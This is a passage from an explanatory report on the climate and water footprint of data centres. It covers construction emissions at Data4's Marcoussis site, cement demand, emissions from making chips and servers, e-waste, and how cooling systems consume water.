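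The study had no outside critical review, which Data4 acknowledges in a footnote. The international standards for lifecycle assessment call for one when a company publishes results to a general audience. A reviewer might have caught some inconsistencies. Data4 and APL state a PUE of 1.43, based on 3.0 MW for servers and 1.34 MW for everything else, but their emissions figures assume 3.5 MW for servers (70% of 5 MW) and 0.84 MW for everything else, which gives a PUE of 1.24. The 39% and 48% are shares of 13.75 kilotonnes, the total before a credit for recycling metal and concrete at the end of the building's life, not of 12.6 kilotonnes. The English summary equates the footprint with the emissions of just under 300 French people, but the French calculation behind that number counts only the electricity an average European uses.

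It is simple to add the servers' electricity. Data4 and APL assumed that the servers would draw 70% of the site's IT capacity on average:

5 MW × 70% × 8,760 hours × 20 years = 613,200 MWh

This electricity accounts for 18,396 tonnes of emissions at 30 g per kWh and 245,280 tonnes at 400 g per kWh. The table applies the same rate to the electricity for cooling and losses, so that the whole site is treated as drawing from one grid.

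| tCO2e over 20 years | As published | With servers, at 30 g per kWh | With servers, at 400 g per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making materials and equipment | 5,353 | 5,353 | 5,353 |
| Transport to site and building work | 1,239 | 1,239 | 1,239 |
| Generator fuel, refrigerant and maintenance | 2,292 | 2,292 | 2,292 |
| Electricity for cooling and losses | 4,870 | 4,415 | 58,864 |
| Electricity for servers | left out | 18,396 | 245,280 |
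| Total | 13,754 | 31,695 | 313,028 |
| Share from making materials and equipment | 39% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Share with transport and building work | 48% | 21% | 2.1% |

Making materials and equipment accounts for 16% of emissions at the 33 g per kWh implied by the study, and 10% on the average French grid. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* that electricity for 403 large American sites emits 545 g per kWh. At that rate, the share would be 1.3%.

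The building's assumed lifetime also matters, though less. Data4 and APL used 20 years, while ADEME's rules suggest 50 for a data centre. With a 50-year lifetime, only two-fifths of the shell's emissions would count towards those 20 years, lowering the building's share from 17% to about 13%. Including the manufacture of the servers would lower it further. Schön and colleagues cite two studies that include computing hardware. Construction accounted for less than 5% of emissions in the study of Google's AI chips and less than 1% in the study of a Mistral language model.

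The Marcoussis figures also help fill the gap in CA3's permit documents. At 1,318 tonnes per megawatt, CA3's roughly 66 MW of computing capacity would mean 87,000 tonnes for the building and its plant, or 4,350 tonnes a year over 20 years. That is 4% of the emissions from CA3's electricity at full load, and slightly more than the combined emissions from its generator tests, waste, refrigerant and vehicles. An American building with different concrete and cooling could be well above or below this.

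### Cement for American data centres

The most widely quoted figure for the United States comes from RMI, an environmental nonprofit. RMI expects data centre expansion there to need 2 million tonnes of cement through 2030, according to *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Energy Connects. Making that cement conventionally would emit 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

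The cement industry now expects data centres to use more cement. *Data Center Market Analysis* (Hebert, 2025), written for the American Cement Association, estimated that they would use 247,000 tonnes in 2025 and about 290,000 in 2026. Fourteen months later, the association published *ACA's Summer Economic Forecast Predicts No Relief from High Inflation* (2026), which put annual use at 625,000 to 725,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2028. At that rate, American builders would use RMI's 2 million tonnes by about the end of 2028.

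These tonnages are estimates, not counts of deliveries. Hebert multiplied construction spending by an estimate of cement use, about 13 tonnes per million dollars (at 2009 prices). This is about two-thirds of the rate for offices, because only about 30% of a data centre's budget goes on the structure, compared with 55% for an office. But data centres cost three to four times as much per square foot as offices, so they still use at least twice as much cement for the same floor area. The method's weakness is that if transformers and chillers become more expensive, or AI sites need more of them, the cement forecast rises even if no more concrete is used, unless the analyst also lowers the rate per dollar.

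*Cement*, a US Geological Survey summary (Hatfield, 2026), puts American consumption at about 110 million tonnes in 2025. Even under the higher forecast, data centres would use only around 0.6% of that, so stopping all data centre construction would barely affect the cement industry's emissions.

Cement's emissions are also small compared with those from electricity. Guidi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generating power for 2,132 American data centres emitted 105.6 million tonnes in a year. RMI's total for cement emissions through 2030 equals about a week of that. The association's higher forecast implies 0.6 to 0.7 million tonnes a year, less than 1% of the power emissions. Powering the country's data centres emits about as much as making all the cement the country uses, which is roughly 100 million tonnes at 0.9 tonnes of emissions per tonne of cement.

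The figure of 105.6 million tonnes could be somewhat high, since it depends on how the researchers matched data centres to power stations. It is based on 193 TWh of electricity, and *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the same total for 2024 by a different method. At the average American rate of about 370 g per kWh, generating that much electricity would emit 71 million tonnes, and cement would still come to no more than 1%.

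Cement is only part of construction, and national emissions from the rest are harder to estimate. Two rough calculations from the Marcoussis data differ widely. The first uses concrete's share of construction emissions, which was about a sixth at Marcoussis. If the same holds in the United States, the cement forecast implies about 4 million tonnes a year for buildings and plant together. The second uses electricity consumption, which Smith and colleagues project will rise in American data centres from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030. At Marcoussis's ratio of consumption to capacity, this growth would require about 10 GW of new IT capacity a year. Building it would emit about 13 million tonnes a year, at 1,318 tonnes per megawatt.

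At Marcoussis's rate of concrete per megawatt, the forecast cement would build only about 3 GW a year. Either American builders use far less concrete per megawatt, which is plausible for dense AI halls, or the cement forecast is too low. Construction emissions would then be between 4% and one-eighth of the 2023–24 power emissions. The upper end exceeds the shares for a single building on a similar grid because the industry is building so fast. A year of construction now serves sites that will run for decades, while the power figure covers only the sites already running.

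### Why the building can still matter

The best argument for cutting these emissions is that they are fixed once the materials are made, whereas an operator can still switch to cleaner electricity in the building's tenth year. At Marcoussis, making, delivering and installing everything emitted as much as the site's electricity would in about five months at a carbon intensity of 400 g per kWh, or in almost six years at 30 g.

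Advocates also point out that construction emissions come early. This matters for warming over the next few decades, because by 2050 a tonne released in 2026 will have warmed the planet for longer than one released in 2040. It matters much less for eventual warming, which depends mainly on total carbon dioxide emissions. Timing alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to prioritise cutting a tonne from cement over cutting several tonnes from gas turbines.

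Cleaner grids raise the building's share of emissions, but slowly. If the Marcoussis building drew power from a grid whose carbon intensity fell steadily from 400 g per kWh to zero over 20 years, materials and equipment would still account for only 3.3% of total emissions. The share becomes large where electricity is already clean, as in France, or under market-based accounting. Large technology companies with climate targets often use this method for their electricity, which helps explain their interest in concrete.

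They are also large enough customers to influence what gets made. Cement producers have little reason to build a cleaner plant without a buyer, and a company that needs concrete for many similar buildings can promise to buy for years. The benefit could then extend to the 99% of American cement that isn't used in data centres.

### Lower-carbon concrete and timber

The cheapest way to reduce cement's emissions is to use less clinker. Portland-limestone cement replaces some of it with ground limestone that has not been heated in a kiln. Judging from Hatfield's figures, it made up about 60% of American cement shipments in the first nine months of 2025, so a builder who specifies it is following normal practice. Blast furnace slag and fly ash from coal power stations can replace much more of the clinker. ForConstructionPros' *U.S. Had Record High Of Slag Shipped In 2025* (2026) reports shipments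 of more than 4 million tonnes of slag cement and lists data centres among the reasons. But slag is a by-product of making iron in blast furnaces, so supplies will shrink as steelmakers move away from them. If slag is scarce, a data centre that uses more of it may simply leave less for other projects.

Data4 used a slag-based cement for the foundations at Marcoussis, and says it now also uses hollow prefabricated floor slabs that halve the concrete needed. Together with low-carbon concrete, the slabs have cut the carbon footprint of each new megawatt by 13% since 2022. The saving is modest because concrete is a minor part of the total, and Data4 will probably have to tackle its cooling and electrical equipment to reach its target of a 38% cut by 2030. The 13% cut saves about 170 tonnes per megawatt, from a base of 1,318 tonnes. Running that megawatt emits as much in about three weeks on electricity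 that emits 400 g per kWh, or in nine months at 30 g.

Using less material can work as well as changing it. Amazon reports saving about 115 tonnes by removing the concrete topping from a mezzanine floor and leaving only the steel beams.

Replacing clinker often makes concrete harden more slowly, which is an obstacle because data centre builders are usually in a hurry. Meta (2025) developed an AI tool to find lower-carbon mixes that cure faster, used one of the mixes at a data centre construction site, and released the tool publicly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are also testing lower-carbon concrete together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, according to Data Center Frontier's *Open Compute Project Teams with Hyperscalers to Advance Low-Carbon 'Green Concrete'*. Shared tests could help because engineers are reluctant to approve a mix without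 a record of use.

Timber can replace some of the concrete and steel. In 2024 Microsoft announced two data centres in northern Virginia built partly from cross-laminated timber, panels of boards glued together in alternating directions. It estimated that the design would have 35% less embodied carbon than a conventional steel building and 65% less than one of precast concrete. A 35% reduction in the shell's emissions alone would save about 880 tonnes at Marcoussis, or 13% of construction emissions. The actual saving depends on how the forest is managed and what happens to the wood when the building is demolished.

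Cement makers can eliminate the carbon dioxide that comes from limestone only by changing the chemistry or capturing the gas at the kiln. The start-up Sublime Systems makes cement with an electrochemical process instead of a kiln, and Brimstone starts from rock that contains no carbonate. Energy Connects reports that both have agreements with technology companies. Microsoft can buy up to 622,500 tonnes of cement from Sublime over six to nine years, about the low end of the industry's forecast for all American data centres in a single year. The agreement has not yet secured that supply. The Trump administration withdrew roughly $1.6 billion of federal support for cleaner concrete in 2025. Sublime, which lost $87 million of government funding, laid off 10% of its staff that December and paused construction of its factory in Holyoke, Massachusetts.

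## Making the servers and chips

Data4 left its customers' computers out of the Marcoussis study. Making these computers emits greenhouse gases, mostly at factories in Asia, and operators replace them every few years.

### Where the emissions arise

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines build circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, they coat it with a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and rinse off the residue. An advanced processor takes many hundreds of steps, and the machines and clean-room fans run day and night. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC attributes about half of its emissions to the electricity it buys (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, 2025).

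Chip plants emit fluorinated gases, which they use to etch silicon and to clean the chambers where they deposit films. In etching, the electrically charged gas reacts with the silicon and carries it away. Some of the gas passes through without reacting, and a kilogram of one common type, carbon tetrafluoride, warms the climate about as much as 6.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants therefore burn or break down the leftover gas before it reaches the chimney. Equipment that destroys 99% of the gas releases a tenth as much as equipment that destroys 90%.

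Making the memory often causes more emissions than making the processor. AI accelerators carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and each layer in a stack is a chip made in the same kind of plant as the processor. Nvidia estimates that memory causes 49% of the emissions from making a board of eight B200 GPUs. The GPUs and other processing chips cause 28%, and the heatsinks and other cooling parts 12%. Most of the rest comes from assembly, circuit boards and connectors.

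### Google's assessment of its own chips

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Google, assessed five versions of the company's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). For each machine, they counted the TPUs, the host computer that feeds them data, freight and a share of the building. They left out racks, network equipment and separate storage.

They assumed that a machine lasts six years. They took power readings every five minutes across Google's data centres, averaged them over a month and multiplied by a PUE of 1.10, rather than assuming a utilisation rate. They used two emission rates for electricity, 366 g per kWh, which was the location-based average for Google's sites in 2023, and 135 g per kWh by the market-based method.

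| kg CO2e per chip over six years | TPU v5p (2023) | TPU v6e (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Making and shipping the TPU | 585 | 323 |
| Making and shipping its share of the host | 299 | 260 |
| Share of the building | 218 | 109 |
| Electricity at 366 g per kWh | 11,532 | 5,759 |
| Electricity at 135 g per kWh | 4,288 | 2,141 |
| Embodied share at 366 g | 9% | 11% |
| Embodied share at 135 g | 20% | 24% |

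*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) adds figures for the 2025 chip, Ironwood. Ironwood's embodied share is about 8% by the location-based method and 23% by the market-based one, again over six years. Making an Ironwood chip emits more than making a v5p, but Ironwood is so much faster that embodied emissions per calculation fell by a factor of about 3.8.

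The great strength of the study by Schneider and colleagues is its power readings, which show that TPUs draw on average only a sixth to a half of their rated maximum. An analyst who assumes the maximum therefore greatly understates the importance of manufacturing. The manufacturing estimates are harder to check because Google does not disclose several chip sizes, production yields and gas treatment rates.

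Freight adds more here than in most hardware footprints. Manufacturing accounted for 2,277 kg of the footprint of one machine with eight v5e chips, and shipping added another 471 kg, largely because chips and circuit boards are flown across the ocean.

### Assessments of Nvidia's GPUs

For *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip from 2020 to 2023. They weighed the parts, ground them up and measured the metals in them. Their study covers a single GPU card from mining to disposal, but excludes the host server and cooling. Assuming three years of constant use at the full 400 watts on the French grid, they found that electricity caused about 87% of the climate effect. For a card used to train GPT-4 on Iowa's dirtier grid, the figure was 96%. Assuming full power raises electricity's share and assuming a short life lowers it, so the two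 partly offset each other.

Nvidia's own carbon footprints cover less of the life cycle. They count emissions from a board of eight GPUs up to the factory gate, and exclude the host computer, delivery, use and disposal. They therefore require no assumptions about the servers' lifetime, utilisation or electricity grid. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent per board, or 164 kg per GPU. The equivalent summary for the newer B200 gives 2,274 kg per board, or 284 kg per GPU. The consultancy WSP did both assessments, and outside reviewers checked them against international standards.

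Nvidia reports that embodied emissions per 10^18 calculations fell by 24% between the two boards, from 0.66 g to 0.50 g. Both figures match four years of non-stop running at the boards' highest advertised speed, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. Real work is much slower. Schneider and colleagues' results imply that Google's TPUs averaged 10 to 22% of a top speed that doesn't rely on skipping zeros. At similar rates, the B200's embodied emissions per calculation would be roughly ten to twenty times Nvidia's figure. The 24% fall would still hold if both boards ran at the same fraction of their top speed.

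Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated manufacturing emissions for 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. They, too, stopped at the factory gate. Their formula for a card, in kilograms of CO2e, is

1.97 × A + 3.45 × (M ÷ 1.876) + 33.4

where A is the area of the processor in square centimetres and M the memory in gigabytes. The last term covers the board, casing and heatsink. Emissions rose from about 50 kg per card to about 200 kg over the period, mainly because memory grew.

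The formula uses the emissions of a 2016–17 Intel chip for every processor and the same memory density for every card, so it probably understates emissions from recent processors and overstates those from recent memory. This helps explain why Morand and colleagues estimate 225 kg for the H100, while Nvidia estimates 164 kg. The two estimates also seem to cover different versions of the card. The 225 kg figure fits a version with 96 GB of memory, while the formula gives 197 kg for the 80 GB version that Nvidia assessed.

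Including more equipment in the assessment changes the result far more than the choice of formula does. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers 1,456 H100s in the French supercomputer Jean Zay and uses Nvidia's figure for the GPUs themselves. *Green500* (2026) covers Kuma, a cluster of 80 H100 servers, including its network, storage, administration servers and spare parts.

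| What counts as "an H100" | kg CO2e per GPU |
|---|---|
| The GPU and its share of the board (Nvidia) | 164 |
| One card, by formula (Morand and colleagues) | 225 |
| With its share of the host server (Jean Zay) | 514 |
| With storage as well (Jean Zay) | 885 |
| With network, storage and spares (Kuma) | 1,210 |

The last figure is more than seven times the first. Kuma's total, spread over six years at full utilisation, comes to 23 g per GPU-hour. *Green500* puts emissions from electricity at 40 to 500 g per GPU-hour, depending on the grid, and embodied emissions at 10 to 60% of that. The lower end should be about 5% by the paper's own figures (23 g against 500 g).

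Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000. That is close to the higher forecast for emissions from a year's cement in American data centres, but the cards were sold worldwide and the estimate excludes the servers that house them. Sales have since risen, exceeding a million cards in every quarter of 2025.

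Cleaner electricity in Asia could cut these emissions substantially. Schneider and colleagues calculate that running chip factories on 90% carbon-free power would reduce manufacturing emissions by 47%. Greenpeace East Asia's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled* puts the renewable share of electricity at only 24% among 20 leading suppliers in the region. The near-tripling in that title is less certain, because Nvidia changed its method during the period, replacing estimates based on spending with suppliers' own data for key parts. According to Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*, the company matches all its own electricity use with clean power. Its two climate targets cover its own operations and the GPUs its customers run, but not chip manufacturing.

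### One server over five years

A recent AI server shows how these figures compare with electricity use. The DGX B300 holds eight Nvidia GPUs and draws about 14.5 kW, according to M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025). Nvidia's footprint for the B200 board is the nearest starting point, at 2,274 kg. The newer server has 2.3 TB of GPU memory instead of 1.44 TB, which adds about 670 kg at the same emissions per gigabyte. Google's eight-chip v6e host, at 8 × 260 kg, can stand in for the rest of the server:

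2,274 + 670 + 2,080 ≈ 5,000 kg, or 5.0 tonnes

Running at half its maximum power, with a PUE of 1.13, the server would account for about 359,000 kWh over five years. The average grid below has a carbon intensity of 366 g per kWh, which is Google's figure. The clean grid has 31 g per kWh, the average for Google's sites in regions where carbon-free sources cover more than 90% of hourly demand.

| | Average grid | Clean grid |
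|---|---|---|
| Making the server | 5.0 t | 5.0 t |
| Electricity at half draw | 131 t | 11.1 t |
| Manufacturing share at half draw | 3.7% | 31% |
| Manufacturing share at full draw | 1.9% | 18% |

At half draw, emissions from electricity match those from manufacturing after about ten weeks on the average grid and more than two years on the clean grid. The 5.0 tonnes for manufacturing leave out network and storage equipment, which Kuma's figures suggest could double the total. Manufacturing's share of emissions at half draw would then be about 7% on the average grid and 47% on the clean grid, before counting the electricity that the extra equipment uses.

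### How often operators replace the hardware

Falk and colleagues assumed a service life of three years for a GPU after reviewing records from large clusters. Google and the operators of Kuma assume six years, and the assessment of Jean Zay uses ten. Some chips fail, but operators replace many that still work because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. Jouppi and colleagues point out that power for new data centres is increasingly hard to secure, which gives operators a strong reason to get more computing from each kilowatt.

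A megawatt of capacity takes about 69 servers like the one above, and making them emits roughly 350 tonnes. Replacing them every five years over a 20-year building life brings the total to 1,390 tonnes, about as much as the building and its plant emitted per megawatt at Marcoussis. A three-year cycle raises the total to 2,300 tonnes, and a ten-year cycle lowers it to 690. These totals assume that manufacturing emissions per kilowatt stay the same from one generation of servers to the next.

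Early replacement can still reduce emissions if the new chip saves enough electricity. Google's v6e chip uses 0.86 kWh for 10^18 calculations, while the v5e uses 2.16 kWh. If Google replaced v5e machines with v6e ones and ran the same work, the electricity savings would offset the emissions from making the new machines in about five months if the electricity emitted 366 g of CO2e per kWh. At 31 g per kWh, it would take nearly five years.

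Moving from the v4 to the v5p saves much less, cutting energy use from 1.93 to 1.65 kWh. The same calculation gives 2.7 years on the average grid and about 32 years on the clean one, which is far longer than the chips would last. On clean grids, keeping machines that still work is therefore often the better choice. If the operator uses the new chips to do more work, total emissions may not fall at all.

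Old chips can also be reused. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) examines a system that runs language models on Nvidia V100 GPUs for five years after they have already spent three in a data centre. Reuse causes no new manufacturing emissions for those GPUs, but they use more electricity per task than current GPUs, so the benefit again depends on the carbon intensity of the grid.

### Metals and electronic waste

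Manufacturing matters far more for metals and toxic pollution than for the climate. In Falk and colleagues' assessment of the A100, manufacturing accounts for at least 85% of the depletion of minerals and metals over the card's life, and at least 99% of the cancer-related toxicity. The depletion measure weights each metal by its scarcity, so a gram of gold counts for much more than a gram of copper. The toxicity measure covers potential harm from pollutants at mines, smelters and factories, but not the air inside a data centre.

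The copper heatsink, which carries heat away from the chip, accounts for about 80% of the metal depletion from making the card and 91% of the cancer-related toxicity. The processor and memory cause 82% of manufacturing's climate effect but use little scarce metal. Design changes that reduce the climate effect may therefore do little to reduce metal depletion, and vice versa. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that power supplies also become an important source of metal depletion when the whole server is counted.

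Trends in metal use are much less certain. Morand and colleagues' estimates of metal depletion barely change from card to card because they assume every card has the same board, casing and heatsink, which account for nearly all of it. The estimates therefore cannot show whether newer cards, which have larger heatsinks, use more metal.

If a 130 kW rack weighs 1.5 tonnes, as assumed earlier, a data centre with 1 GW of racks would discard about 11,500 tonnes of electronic waste each time it replaced them all. Recyclers can recover the steel, aluminium and copper, and extract gold, silver, palladium and platinum from shredded circuit boards. Schneider and colleagues estimate that recovering these materials could offset at most 4% of a machine's embodied emissions. The offset is small because most of these emissions come from processing silicon into chips, which shredding destroys. Recycling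 is worthwhile mainly because it reduces mining and keeps toxic metals out of soil and water.

Disposal causes at least 35% of the A100's freshwater toxicity, according to Falk and colleagues. The true share may be higher, because their data cover only legal disposal. Some electronic waste ends up in informal workshops, where people without protective equipment burn cables or use acid to extract metals.

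### Water for chip plants

Chip plants rinse wafers after many manufacturing steps. Even a trace of salt or dust can ruin a circuit, so they use ultrapure water, which they make by filtering ordinary water, forcing it through membranes and removing the remaining dissolved salts. The rinse water picks up acids, fluoride and metals, so the plant must treat it before reusing or discharging it. Plants also evaporate water to cool their machinery.

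Xylem, which sells water equipment, and the research firm Global Water Intelligence project that chip making will add far more to water demand than data centres will. Xylem benefits from forecasts of high demand for water treatment, so the ranking is worth checking with a rough calculation for the server above.

If each wafer takes 15,000 litres of water, a deliberately high figure, and 60% of its area becomes working chips, each square centimetre of working chip takes about 35 litres. At Morand and colleagues' memory density, the eight GPUs contain about 1,230 square centimetres of memory, and their processors might add 130. Together they would need about 48,000 litres. Doubling that to account for the host's chips gives roughly 100,000 litres.

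Running at half power, the server uses about 318,000 kWh of electricity over five years. If the data centre evaporates 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling, that comes to 318,000 litres, three times as much as making the chips. Chip making uses more water than cooling only at sites that evaporate less than about 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, which may include many AI sites, especially those with dry cooling. But chip plants return much of their water to rivers after treatment, while evaporated water is lost to the local supply, so chip making compares better if only the water not returned is counted.

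Chip plants use their water before a server starts work, while cooling uses water over the following years, so fast growth raises the chip plants' share of the water used in a given year. Even so, making 4 million GPUs a year at 12,500 litres each would take about 50 billion litres. AI-focused data centres used roughly 140 TWh in 2025. Cooling them would evaporate around 100 billion litres at 1 litre per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, or 30 billion at 0.3 litres.

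These estimates do not support a large lead for chip making if the projection covers only chips for AI data centres. A large lead is more plausible if the projection also includes chips for phones, cars and everything else, but then most of the added water use has little to do with data centres. The demand also falls in different places, because a new chip plant concentrates its water use in one city, often in Taiwan, South Korea or the American Southwest.

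## How cooling uses water

A data centre can use almost no water for cooling, or more than 2 litres for every kilowatt-hour its servers draw. Most of the difference comes from how the site releases heat outdoors.

### From the chip to the outside air

Heat leaves a large data centre through up to three loops of moving fluid, which Masanet describes in order.

The *IT loop* carries heat out of the racks. In an air-cooled hall, fans blow cool air through the servers. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps usually push treated water, often mixed with antifreeze, through metal plates that sit on the hottest chips. The plates don't remove all the heat. Weller and Nichols (2026), in *Sustainable Data Centers*, assumed in their simulations of Texas sites that liquid removes 80% of the heat and air removes the rest from the remaining components.

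The *primary loop* cools the fluid that comes out of the racks. In a heat exchanger, the warm air or liquid heats a separate circuit of water without mixing with it. That water flows to a chiller, where its heat evaporates a refrigerant. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot enough to pass the heat on as it condenses. The compressor uses a lot of electricity, which also becomes heat that the site must remove.

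The *outdoor heat rejection loop* carries heat from the chiller to equipment on the roof or beside the building. This equipment passes the heat to the outside air or, at a few sites, to a river, a lake or the sea.

In cool weather, operators can bypass the chiller and cool the racks using only the outdoor equipment and a heat exchanger. Engineers call this free cooling, although the fans and pumps still use electricity. Some air-cooled sites blow filtered outside air straight through the servers and spray water into the air to cool it when it is too warm.

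### Why evaporation takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30°C absorbs roughly 2,430 kilojoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so the water needed to carry away one kilowatt-hour is

3,600 ÷ 2,430 ≈ 1.5 kg, or 1.5 litres

Water absorbs far less heat when it warms than when it evaporates. A litre absorbs only about 42 kilojoules as it warms by 10°C, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes about 86 litres.

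Evaporation at real sites can be higher or lower than 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. In cold weather, the air takes up some of the heat by getting warmer, which reduces evaporation. Chillers and electrical losses add heat, which increases it. If losses add 7% to the servers' heat, as Weller and Nichols assume, and chillers add another 20%, evaporation rises to about 1.9 litres. Very hot, dry air can raise it further because the air itself then heats the water.

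The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's computing centre in Colorado would use 1.42 litres of water per kilowatt-hour if it relied on cooling towers alone, according to slides from the laboratory (NREL, 2019).

### Outdoor equipment

How far outdoor equipment can cool water depends on two temperatures. The dry-bulb temperature is the ordinary air temperature. Outside air cannot cool water below it without evaporation or a chiller. The wet-bulb temperature is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air moving past it. Evaporation can cool water almost to this temperature, which is lower when the air is drier.

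In a desert city, the gap between the air temperature and the wet-bulb temperature is large. *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and Das, 2026) uses design weather for El Paso with an air temperature of 38.8°C and a wet-bulb temperature of about 17.4°C. The city is hotter than this for only about 35 hours a year.

| Equipment | How it gives off heat | What limits its cooling | Water lost on site |
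|---|---|---|---|
| Open cooling tower | Sprays the loop's own water into moving air | Wet-bulb temperature | Evaporates whenever it runs |
| Closed-circuit tower | Sprays separate water over sealed coils | Wet-bulb temperature | Evaporates whenever the sprays run |
| Adiabatic cooler | Blows air over sealed coils and wets the air first on hot days | Dry-bulb temperature, or close to wet-bulb when wet | Evaporates in warm hours only |
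| Dry cooler | Blows air over sealed coils | Dry-bulb temperature | None |
| Once-through cooling | Pumps water from a river, lake or sea past a heat exchanger and returns it warmer | Temperature of the water body | Almost none, despite a very large flow |

Open towers produce the coldest water for a given size, but they expose it to dirt, which can clog liquid-cooled equipment. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) therefore model closed-circuit towers in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*.

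Dry coolers compensate for warm air by moving more of it, and fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed. Slowing the fans by 20% therefore cuts their power by about half. Wetting the air on a hot day cools it, so the fans can run more slowly.

### One site, four quantities of water

Reports on data centres use four easily confused measures of water. *Withdrawal* is water taken from a river, lake or aquifer. *Input* is water that enters the site, *discharge* is water that leaves it as liquid, and *consumption* is input minus discharge.

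Suppose 10 MW of servers run at full load, using 240,000 kWh a day. Their cooling tower evaporates 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. To stop minerals from building up, it also drains one litre for every two it evaporates, the same ratio that Weller and Nichols assume. The water utility loses a tenth of what it takes from the river to leaks in its pipes.

| Quantity | Litres a day | Litres per kWh |
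|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 600,000 | 2.50 |
| Input | 540,000 | 2.25 |
| Discharge | 180,000 | 0.75 |
| Consumption | 360,000 | 1.50 |

All four figures are correct for this site. Once-through cooling would make the differences between them even larger, because at 86 litres per kilowatt-hour it would withdraw more than 20 million litres a day and consume almost none of it.

Comparisons with households often mix up water input and water consumption. Masanet puts indoor use in an average American home at 522 litres a day, but this is input, most of which goes back down the drain. The example site takes in as much water as about 1,030 homes. Dividing its consumption by 522 litres gives 690 homes, but that compares evaporated water with water that households mostly return.

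### Water usage effectiveness

The standard measure of a site's water efficiency is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water it uses in a year divided by the kilowatt-hours its IT equipment uses. Lower is better, and zero is ideal. Definitions differ on what counts as water use.

The industry group The Green Grid proposed the measure in 2011. Its definition speaks of "annual water usage" and includes water drained from towers, which implies input. An international standard published in 2022, ISO/IEC 30134-9, has a general formula that subtracts all the water leaving the site, but it also sets out three categories of measurement:

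- Category 1 counts input only.
- Category 2 subtracts water that leaves for non-industrial reuse, such as watering a park.
- Category 3 also adds water used to generate the site's electricity, and subtracts rainwater and water for industrial reuse.

The example site has a WUE of 2.25 under Category 1 and 1.5 under the general formula. Under Category 2, it is 2.25 if the drained water goes to a sewer and 1.5 if the city uses it for irrigation. Including the water used by power stations makes a much bigger difference. NREL's computing centre had a WUE of 0.7 for on-site water alone and 5.4 with the water used to generate its electricity.

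None of the 31 studies that Masanet reviewed indicated which category its WUE figures came from. Of the studies that estimated on-site water use, more than a third divided it by the site's total electricity use instead of the IT equipment's. At a PUE of 1.4, dividing by the total would lower a WUE of 2.25 to 1.6 without saving any water.

Published averages differ by more than these definitions can explain. Arup's *Strategic design for water-conscious data centres* (2025) gives 1.8 as today's average, while Weller and Nichols cite 0.38 for American data centres in 2023. Masanet found assumptions for the American average in 2030 that ranged from 0.22 to 2.5. The high figure is based on mostly air-cooled racks with evaporative cooling, and the low figure on a large shift to advanced liquid cooling.

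### What "closed loop" does and does not mean

Operators often describe liquid-cooled sites as "closed-loop", which usually means that the same liquid circulates through the servers in sealed pipes. The term does not cover how the heat leaves the site. The sealed loop can pass its heat to an open cooling tower, which evaporates as much water as it would for air-cooled servers giving off the same heat. Even a closed-circuit tower consumes water, because water sprayed on the outside of its sealed coils evaporates.

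Filling the cooling pipes takes relatively little water. For a site with 100 MW of IT capacity, Masanet estimates that the first fill of the primary loop takes 468,000 to 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. The estimate is based on a rule of thumb of 11 to 38 litres per ton of cooling (a unit of about 3.5 kW). The review's stated capacity of 34,000 tons would give slightly less, equivalent to two to seven homes. The other loops would add to this, and operators occasionally flush and refill them.

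If the same 100 MW evaporated 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would lose 150,000 litres an hour, which would add up to the larger fill within ten hours. A company that advertises filling its pipes only once may therefore be describing a very small part of its water use, or nearly all of it if the outdoor equipment evaporates no water. WUE excludes the first fill in either case.

"Zero-water" cooling usually means the site evaporates no water to remove heat. Staff still use water, and many halls need some to humidify the air, since very dry air allows static electricity to build up and damage equipment. CA3, the air-cooled site in Santa Clara, comes close to zero. Its planned use of 3.5 million litres a year is about 0.006 litres per kilowatt-hour if 66 MW of servers run at full load.

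### Trading water for electricity

CA3 also shows that avoiding evaporation can increase electricity use. On the hottest day, its PUE would be about 1.45 (96 MW ÷ 66 MW). Air-cooled chillers have to release heat into hot air in summer, so their compressors work hardest then. An evaporative tower supplies cooler water for the chiller to release heat into, and often makes the chiller unnecessary.

Weller and Nichols simulated several cooling systems in El Paso, hour by hour, for 1 MW of servers and a water loop at 24°C. On a very hot day with a wet-bulb temperature of 17.4°C, a cooling tower could supply 24°C water without a chiller. A dry cooler needs air about 5°C cooler than the water it supplies, so it would need chillers as well whenever the air was above about 19°C.

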